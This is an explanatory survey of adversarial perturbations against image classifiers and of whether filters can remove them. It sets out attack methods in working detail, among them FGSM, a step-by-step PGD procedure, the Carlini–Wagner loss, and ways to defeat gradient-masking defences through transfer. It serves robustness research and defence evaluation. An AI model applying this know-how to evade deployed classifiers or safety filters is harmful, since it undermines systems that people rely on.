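# Adversarial perturbations in image classifiers and whether filtering can remove them

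## What an adversarial perturbation is and what a filter would have to do

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a neural network mislabel it. A person would give the altered image the same label as the original, and often could not tell the two apart. Two research groups independently published methods for computing such changes in 2013, and people have been trying to protect classifiers from them ever since. One natural defence is a filter that runs before or beside the classifier and either removes the perturbation or rejects the image. Such defences have a poor record. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and that stronger attackers then broke them.

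### From pixels to confidence

An image classifier is a function. Its input is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the common practice of scaling each number to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes the list through a series of layers, most of which multiply it by a matrix and then apply a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logits. A final step, the softmax function, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

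$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Here Z(x)_i is the logit of class i for the image x. The network's label, C(x), is the class with the highest softmax score, and its confidence is that score. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the confidence is 0.94. Confidence depends only on how far the top logit is above the others, so doubling all three logits raises it to 0.997, although the label and the ranking of the classes stay the same.

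If a network is calibrated, about 94% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.94 are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their confidence implied. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce its error score by raising its confidence, and a large network has ample capacity to do so. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer networks were instead underconfident on ordinary photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap of about 9 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. On corrupted or unusual images, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in both old and new networks.

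Better calibration would not help much here anyway, because calibration is an average over images from some ordinary source. A calibrated network can still have any level of confidence on an image that somebody chose because the network gets it wrong. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred images by random mutation, keeping whichever ones raised the network's score for some class. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced images that looked like static or abstract patterns but that a digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. Mutating single pixels worked less well against a network with 1,000 classes. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only about 22%, though 45 classes still had an image scoring 99% or more.

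A theorem about ReLU networks gives a reason to expect something like this. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU, the most common non-linear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) within each. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate. Under a very mild condition, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, so the confidence tends to 1. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs therefore cannot catch these inputs. Pixel values stop at 1, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but the bred images of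 Nguyen and colleagues lay within the normal pixel range.

### Defining "small"

The bred images had no original, whereas an adversarial example in the usual sense starts from a real image x. The attacker looks for a nearby image x′ that the classifier gets wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write the requirement that x′ be nearby as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures distance and ε is the perturbation budget. This assumes that no change within the budget alters what the image really shows.

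An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder. The difference matters most when there are many similar classes, because an untargeted attack can then succeed by getting a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman, which proves little. For this reason, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used targeted attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* when they tested photographs with 1,000 possible labels.

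Three distances dominate the literature. L0 counts the pixels that differ, however large the difference. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by at most ε. L2 is ordinary Euclidean length:

$$\|x - x'\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

Most experiments use one of three collections of images:

- MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square.
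- CIFAR-10, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes it, has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck.
- ImageNet, in the version behind the *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

A common budget on CIFAR-10 is an L∞ distance of 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If the attacker uses the full allowance on all of them, the L2 length of the change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An L2 budget of that size allows either a small, even change to the whole image or one conspicuous dot, because turning a single pixel from black to white has an L2 length of √3, or about 1.73. Length also depends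 on the size of the image. On a colour image 256 pixels square, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of nearly 14. Some authors, including Athalye and colleagues, adjust L2 for the number of pixels, which gives budgets as small as 0.005 that are not directly comparable with raw lengths.

None of these distances matches human eyesight, as Carlini and Wagner say. They made Inception v3, a well-known ImageNet classifier, mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which shows how little change an attack can need. An L∞ budget of 0.5 is meaningless because it lets the attacker turn any picture into plain grey. Below that, the right budget depends on the images. Carlini and colleagues observe that people can often still read an MNIST digit after a change of 0.3, while a change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

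Real attackers have no reason to stay within such a budget. Carlini and colleagues accept this but defend the budgets as a minimum test. In their view, resisting small changes does not show that a system will resist realistic attacks, but a system that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail on realistic attacks too. Failing the test is therefore much stronger evidence that a system is vulnerable than passing it is that the system is secure.

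### What the attacker knows

An attacker may or may not have taken the filter into account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a filter exists and computes the perturbation against the classifier alone. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of filter and its training method but does not have the trained filter. This attacker can train a copy, attack the copy, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to work on another. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything, including the filter's parameters, and searches for an image that defeats both the classifier and the filter.

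The zero-knowledge attack is static, whereas an adaptive attack is designed against the whole system, including the filter. This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker can read a model's parameters and compute its gradients (the direction in which to nudge each pixel), while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. NIST defines white-box knowledge broadly enough to include any defences. In practice, though, an attacker can know all of the classifier's parameters and still ignore the filter, which makes the attack static.

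The standard rule in security, Kerckhoffs' principle, is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The defender can still keep small secrets, such as a cryptographic key, if they are easy to replace and an attacker cannot work them out from the system's responses. Random numbers that a filter draws afresh for each image meet these conditions, so Athalye and colleagues gave their attackers everything except those numbers. A fixed random vector added to every output does not meet them, because an attacker can find it by comparing an output with what the model should have produced, and then subtract it.

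Carlini and colleagues call tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Existing attacks were tuned on existing defences, so they may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to security. For instance, a filter that scrambles the gradients stops an attack that relies on them but does not remove any adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues also express regret about the zero-knowledge tests of 2017, which were meant to show that some detectors failed even against an attacker who was not trying to evade them. The two researchers who ran those tests now discourage anyone from citing them as a reason to study such an attacker.

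### Four jobs for a filter

Athalye and colleagues write the simplest kind of filter as a function g that acts before the classifier f, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). For a normal image, g(x) should be close to x, or the classifier will no longer recognise the image.

The simplest choice for g is a fixed transformation, such as blurring the image or rounding its colours to a coarser scale. The aim is to disrupt the perturbation while keeping the content of the picture recognisable. In a more complex method called purification, g rebuilds the image with a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic pictures. The rebuilt picture has to lose the perturbation and still show the same thing, which is not guaranteed because the model adds detail of its own.

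A detector, which may be a second neural network or a statistical test, accepts or rejects an image without changing it. In theory its task is easier, because it doesn't have to find the correct label. It needs a property that adversarial examples have, that ordinary images lack, and that an attacker cannot remove.

Finally, a filter can support a guarantee. For example, if a system adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the resulting labels, it is possible to prove that no change to the image within a certain distance, called the certified radius, will alter the outcome. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to tests where proofs are available, but note that such proofs generally cover a specific set of images and give no assurance about new ones.

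Any defense has to handle every perturbation within the attacker's budget, while the attacker needs only one that it does not handle. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number settings, which makes roughly 10^3,780 possible versions of the image. Random testing reveals almost nothing about a space that large. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attacker can follow gradients to look for such a fault instead of searching at random.

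NIST lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the most promising directions for defence. Of these, only smoothing, the voting method above, works by altering the incoming image. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself by including adversarial examples with their correct labels in its training data. Adversarial training and smoothing both reduce accuracy somewhat on normal images.

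### Measuring success

That drawback lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the system labels correctly. If attacks are rare and mistakes do little harm, even a small drop may outweigh the benefit of filtering.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the system still labels correctly after the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget. The fair way to count is image by image, so that an image counts as correct only if every attack on it failed. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it. If a paper reports 99% and a later attack brings it down to 80%, the 99% was wrong, and Carlini and colleagues want everyone to quote 80% from then on.

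Evaluating a detector requires two more numbers. The detection rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of normal images that it rejects by mistake. Neither is very informative alone, since a detector that rejects every image catches every attack. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and reject images that score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. A useful report gives both rates across the full range of thresholds.

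When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate will probably catch the one attack in 10,000 images, but it will also reject about 100 of the 9,999 normal images. Roughly 99% of its alarms are then false. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change that proportion. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Real detectors have done far worse than this example. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors on CIFAR-10 against a static attack and found that catching 70% of adversarial images meant rejecting 40% of normal ones. With one attack in 10,000 images, that is about 4,000 false alarms per attack.

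How much this matters depends on what happens to a rejected image. NIST describes a commercial system for detecting phishing web pages that sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these cases, or about one in 46, which is a workable rate for a person reviewing them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images without computing any perturbations, and a filter that looks for tiny, optimised pixel changes would not necessarily catch such edits.

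## The first demonstrations and how the perturbations are computed

Attackers were editing inputs by hand long before anyone computed an adversarial image. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the research back to 2004 and to spam filters that gave each word in an email a weight and added up the weights. A spammer could evade such a filter and keep the message readable by misspelling the words that most suggested spam and adding words typical of legitimate email. For any classifier built from smooth functions, even a non-linear one, an attacker can use the gradient to find which changes matter most. Non-linear classifiers had for a while seemed as if they might resist such attacks, because an attacker could not simply read off which changes to make.

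### Two independent discoveries

Biggio, Corona and colleagues turned this into an attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013). In their simplest demonstration, they attacked a linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Starting from an image of a 3, they repeatedly made small changes to its grey levels in the direction that lowered the score for "3". They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, an average of about six per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. The classifier soon classified the image as a 7, although it looked very little like one.

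Biggio and colleagues mainly targeted software that detects malicious PDF files. Adding five to ten keywords to a file was nearly always enough to get it past a linear detector. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker had no access to the detector and instead trained a substitute on 100 files. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, but only because the search stopped early. The networks' scores were nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless files, the networks failed much more often.

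According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to see what a network had learned, so in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* they looked for the smallest change that would move an image from one class to another. They expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost invisible. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes this discovery and that of Biggio's group as concurrent. Goodfellow, who helped to write the Szegedy paper and coined the term "adversarial examples" for it, notes that the work of Biggio's group came out earlier in 2013, but also has an email from 2012 that mentions Szegedy's work.

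For an image x with m pixel values and a chosen wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation r that solves this problem:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range. The first condition is awkward because a label changes abruptly, which gives a search no slope to follow. They therefore replaced it with a penalty:

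$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The loss is smooth and falls as the network's confidence in label l rises, and c sets the penalty for changing the image. They solved the problem with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and adjusted c to find a small change that still produced label l.

The method found an adversarial example for every image tested, on every network. In the best-known demonstration, AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, equivalent to less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. MNIST digits needed about ten times as much distortion, roughly 0.06 for networks with two hidden layers.

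Szegedy and colleagues ran a control experiment with random noise, which showed that the size of a change did not explain its effect on accuracy. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white. It made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to 0%.

### Transfer to other networks

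In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for one network also fool another. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. They then altered test digits until the first network got every one wrong, and gave these digits to the second network. Its error rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same strength. When they scaled up the perturbations from a strength of about 0.06 to 0.1, without changing their direction, the second network's error rate rose to 43%. Random noise of that strength produced an error rate of 2.7%.

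The smallest perturbation that fools one network therefore transfers poorly, and a somewhat larger one in the same direction transfers much better. An attacker can also make transfer more likely by fooling several networks at once. Goodfellow cites a 2016 experiment in which Liu and colleagues made images to fool four ImageNet networks and tested them on a fifth. The fifth network labelled between 0% and 6% of the images correctly, depending on which one was held out. These perturbations were about ten times as strong as those in the ostrich images.

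Any theory of why adversarial examples exist must explain why they transfer between networks. If they came from accidental quirks of one network's training, they should not fool a network trained on different images.

### The fast gradient sign method

Solving an optimisation problem for every image is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

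$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

J is the error score that the network is trained to reduce, θ is the network's parameters and y is the correct label. The gradient contains one number for each pixel value, which is how fast the error would grow if that value rose. The method keeps only the sign of each number, then moves every pixel value up or down by exactly ε, the largest change that an L∞ limit of ε allows. This requires computing only one gradient.

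Their example was a photograph of a panda. A perturbation with an ε of 0.007 changed the output of the classifier GoogLeNet from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the picture with these figures. The two images look identical, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change is too small for an ordinary 8-bit PNG file to store. An attacker who has to supply an image file therefore needs a perturbation that survives rounding. Carlini and Wagner rounded each value to a whole number and, if this weakened the attack, adjusted one pixel value at a time to restore it. This repair never failed in their tests.

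On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25, which still leaves the digits readable. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9% with an average confidence of 79.3%. On CIFAR-10, with an ε of 0.1, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. That ε applies to rescaled pixel values, so it is not directly comparable with the usual 8/255. Because confidence was so high, a filter that rejects uncertain predictions would have let most of the mistakes through.

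### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, scattered among normal images as the rational numbers are among the reals. Ordinary testing would almost never hit a pocket, though there would be one near every image. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler cause, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. In a linear function of many inputs, small changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the output.

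Take a classifier that computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. A perturbation η changes the score as follows:

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + \sum_i w_i \eta_i$$

If no η_i may exceed ε in size, the attacker raises the score most by giving each η_i size ε and the same sign as its weight. Every term in the sum is then positive. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score rises by εmn.

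A colour image 224 pixels square has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If the average weight size m is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, as in the panda example, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by εmn, or about 10.5. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the typical shift is about εm√n, or 0.03. The aligned perturbation therefore has nearly 400 times the effect of the random one, although both change every pixel value by the same amount.

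Suppose the score is the gap between two logits and the correct class leads by 5, which gives it a confidence of 99.3%. The aligned perturbation shifts the score by 10.5, so the wrong class now leads by 5.5, with a confidence of 99.6%. A perturbation with random signs would leave the correct class ahead by roughly 5.

This accounts for the random-noise control and suggests that training on noisy images should give little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by adding random changes of up to ε to the training images. The maxout network's error rate on adversarial digits stayed between 86% and 90%, depending on the type of noise, whereas training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. Combining networks did not help much either. An ensemble of twelve misclassified 87.9% of adversarial digits when the attack targeted one member and 91.1% when it targeted all of them.

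Transfer also follows if networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights. A perturbation only has to line up well enough with the weights, so one that fools the first network will often fool the second. When Goodfellow and colleagues gradually increased ε on a sample digit, the wrong label held over a wide range of values, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. They also found that when a maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified a digit, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

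Radial basis function (RBF) networks, which are strongly non-linear and respond only to inputs close to certain stored points, behaved differently. A shallow one got 55.4% of the adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on normal digits, so a confidence threshold would have worked well. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried were hard to train.

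### Evidence against it

The calculation shows that an aligned change can move a score a long way, but the attack succeeds only if the score moves by more than the correct class's lead. That lead may also grow in a bigger image, because the genuine evidence is spread over more pixels too, so having many inputs is not enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) challenged the linear explanation more directly. It presents an algorithm that finds every point at which a straight line between two images crosses from one of a ReLU network's linear regions to another. If the linear explanation holds exactly, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region, but the line between them passed through many regions. It also tended to pass through more than a line of equal length in a random direction. For normally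 trained networks on one of the two image collections tested, the median ratio of the adversarial count to the random count was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way, because crossing many regions would matter little if the gradient hardly changed between them. They found an average error of more than 250%. Networks trained to resist attacks were more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer regions along a line, which is the opposite of what one would expect if too much linearity were the whole problem.

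Other measurements support the linear account. Carlini and Wagner followed the logit of the target class along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible, because a gradient has thousands of components, and most of them can change while the slope along one line stays fairly steady. Networks are not strictly linear around each image, but thousands of tiny aligned changes still add up to a large one, which is all that the fast gradient sign method requires. This does not explain what the aligned changes represent, which researchers investigated in a 2019 experiment on "non-robust features".

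### Projected gradient descent

If the gradient changes along the way, an attacker does better to take small steps and recompute it after each one. Projected gradient descent does this while keeping the image within the budget. For an L∞ budget, the procedure is:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to every pixel value.
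3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that increases the error. For a targeted attack, use the error for the target label and move in the direction that reduces it.
4. If any value is now more than ε from the original, bring it back to the limit. Then bring any value below 0 or above 1 back into the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, or until the attack stops improving.

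In symbols, with Π standing for the correction in step 4:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y))\big)$$

Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.500, the maximum change ε is 0.031 and the step size α is 0.010. Three upward steps take the value to 0.530. A fourth would take it to 0.540, which exceeds the limit, so it is set to 0.531. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can come down again, which a single large step does not allow. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign, and scales the total change down to length ε whenever it is longer than that.

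The attack on 3s and 7s already had this form, projecting the image back whenever a step moved it too far. Biggio and Roli observe that deep learning researchers later rediscovered the method independently. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced a version that uses gradient signs. Carlini and Wagner compared it with the single-step method and with their own attack, requiring each attack to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives the success rate, followed by the average L∞ size of the successful perturbations.

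| Images | Single gradient-sign step | Repeated gradient-sign steps | Carlini–Wagner L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42% (0.26) | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.16) |
| CIFAR-10 | 51% (0.029) | 100% (0.014) | 100% (0.013) |
| ImageNet | 2% (0.064) | 99% (0.01) | 100% (0.006) |

On ImageNet, the single-step attack failed 98% of the time against a network with no defence, even though the test allowed it to use whatever ε worked best. This is further evidence that networks are not simply linear. It also shows that a weak attack can make a defence look more effective than it is, because most of the attacks the defence seems to stop would have failed anyway.

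### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Projected gradient descent fixes the budget and looks for the worst error within it. The Carlini–Wagner attack goes back to the original question of how small a change can produce a chosen wrong label t. Its L2 version looks for the change δ that solves:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

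The function f measures how far the target's logit is behind the highest of the others. If the target has a logit of 3 and the leading class has 8, f is 5, and the search lowers f by narrowing the gap. With κ set to 0, f stops falling once the target matches the leading class, and after that the search works only to reduce the size of the change. With κ set to 20, f keeps falling until the target leads by 20, so the search continues toward a misclassification with much higher confidence. In a ten-class problem, a lead of 20 means a confidence above 99.99999%.

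To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which cannot leave that range, and searches over w instead. Carlini and Wagner tried different values of c and used the smallest that worked. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary.

They chose this f after comparing seven candidates. The usual training loss, which Szegedy and colleagues had used, did worst. That loss is almost flat where the network is very confident in the correct label and hundreds of thousands of times steeper near the adversarial example, so no single value of c suits both places. The logits change much more evenly.

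The attack is slower than the others but takes at most a few minutes per image. On CIFAR-10, it made the classifier output a randomly chosen target label with an average L2 change of 0.33. This is less than a fifth of the L2 change of 1.74 produced by a full L∞ change of 8/255, in which every pixel value changes by that amount.

Working with logits also defeated defensive distillation, a defence that had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, then trains a second network in the same way to imitate the first one's outputs. The defender removes the division when the second network is put into use. Since that network has learned to produce logits about 100 times larger than normal, its confidence usually rounds to exactly 1 and its gradient to exactly 0. Earlier attacks relied on this gradient,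 so they could make no progress. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image, though the average L2 change on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.33 to 0.60.

Raising κ gave Carlini and Wagner a second way to attack the defended network, without using its gradients. They trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the data. As κ rose from 0 to 20, the share of adversarial examples that transferred from one network to the other increased steadily to nearly 100%. Transfer to a distilled network reached 100%, but only at a κ of 40. A filter that only blocks gradients is vulnerable to the same approach, since the attacker can compute a confident adversarial example on an unprotected model and submit the result.

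### Images that show nothing

The images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved by mutation show a different failure. Unlike an adversarial example, which has a correct label, these images belong to none of the available classes, so the classifier's mistake is to give them any label with confidence. They also have no original for a purification filter to restore, so the sensible response is to reject them.

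On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues evolved small formulas that turn a pixel's position into a colour, which produces regular patterns. After 5,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence in these images was 88%, compared with about 22% for images made by mutating single pixels. The patterns often contained a feature of the target class, such as a baseball's red stitching on white, and repeating the feature tended to raise the confidence slightly.

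Evolutionary search is not needed to find meaningless images that fool a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST. It gave 98.35% of them a digit label with a confidence above one half, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8%. On CIFAR-10, they tried to get a chosen label by adding one gradient step to the noise, and this worked 75% of the time on average.

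Both groups then tried training the network to recognise such images. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images to their MNIST network and retrained it on the ones they had bred. Even after many rounds, they could still breed new images that fooled the retrained network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no mistakes on random noise, without losing accuracy on normal images. Adding one gradient-sign step to the noise fooled it again.

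## The 2019 experiment on whether the perturbations are noise or signal

A filter can clean an image only if the perturbation is separate from what the image shows. If a classifier treats the perturbation as ordinary evidence about the object, a filter that removes it will tend to remove similar evidence from normal images too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) investigated this by training networks on images in which the perturbation was the only reliable clue to the label.

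### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. It might measure how furry an animal looks, or the strength of a pattern too faint for anyone to notice. In the simplest case there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and f has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across all images. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some ρ above 0:

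$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that an attacker is allowed to make to each image, so that for some γ above 0:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose furriness is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the attacker can shift it by at most 0.3. In the worst case y·f(x) is still 0.7, so furriness is robust. A faint texture might separate cats from dogs just as well, but if the attacker can shift it by 2.5, the worst case is −1.5 and the texture indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, so it does not favour furriness over the texture.

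### Training on images that look mislabelled

The main experiment had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use projected gradient descent to perturb the image until the classifier assigns it to that class. The L2 budget was 0.5, so the images looked almost unchanged.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class. A slightly altered picture of a bird might now have the label "cat".
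4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new network would learn nothing about real cats from them.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule in the other. The rule moved every class to the next one on the list, so all birds became "cat" and all deer became "dog". They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images.

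| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret, because random guessing is right 10% of the time. The classes in Restricted ImageNet are very uneven, with dogs making up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it draws on.

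The fixed rule is the harder test. When labels are random, the visible object doesn't predict the label, so the network has little to learn from except the perturbation. Under the fixed rule, a visible bird is always labeled "cat", so a network could score perfectly in training by learning to call birds cats, but it would then get nearly every ordinary test image wrong. The new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted label to only 16.2%.

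As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, which should have learned to avoid non-robust features. A new network trained on those images classified 5.8% of ordinary images correctly and gave 65.5% the shifted label. So the mislabelling alone does not produce the effect.

Under the fixed rule, the new network had never seen a cat labelled "cat", yet it recognised many cats in ordinary, unperturbed photographs. The perturbations towards "cat" must therefore contain something that also occurs in real photographs of cats and that networks can use. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar images would pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images and found that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most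 often fooled the designs that learned the most from those images.

### Could something else explain the result?

The journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that a perturbation can contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack shifts the feature slightly towards each image's new class, which restores a little of the correlation. For the randomly relabelled data, Goh attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to this leakage.

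The fixed rule largely avoids this problem. A bird's robust features still strongly indicate "bird", and a perturbation of 0.1 is too small to reverse that. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team say that leakage was one of their main reasons for including the fixed rule. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%, although it is lower.

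In another reply, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be reconstructing the old one's parameters. If it copies the old network's features and then does well on ordinary images, those features must be useful, as originally claimed.

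*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs a feature that meets the formal definition by adding a useful robust feature to a useless non-robust one. An attacker can flip the sum by changing only the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but observe that a network trained on such features under the fixed rule would fail on ordinary images, and their network did not fail. The experiment therefore supports a narrower concept of non-robust features than their formal definition.

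### Adversarial examples that are "just bugs"

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also make perturbations with almost no useful signal. The method starts with a target classifier f and ten other networks f_i of the same design, each trained from a different random start. For an image x with correct label y and target label t, it searches within the usual budget for an image that minimises:

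$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

The first term falls as f moves towards the wrong label, and the second falls as the other ten networks become more confident in the right one. Any pattern that really suggests "cat" would affect all eleven networks, so the search has to find a pattern that affects only f.

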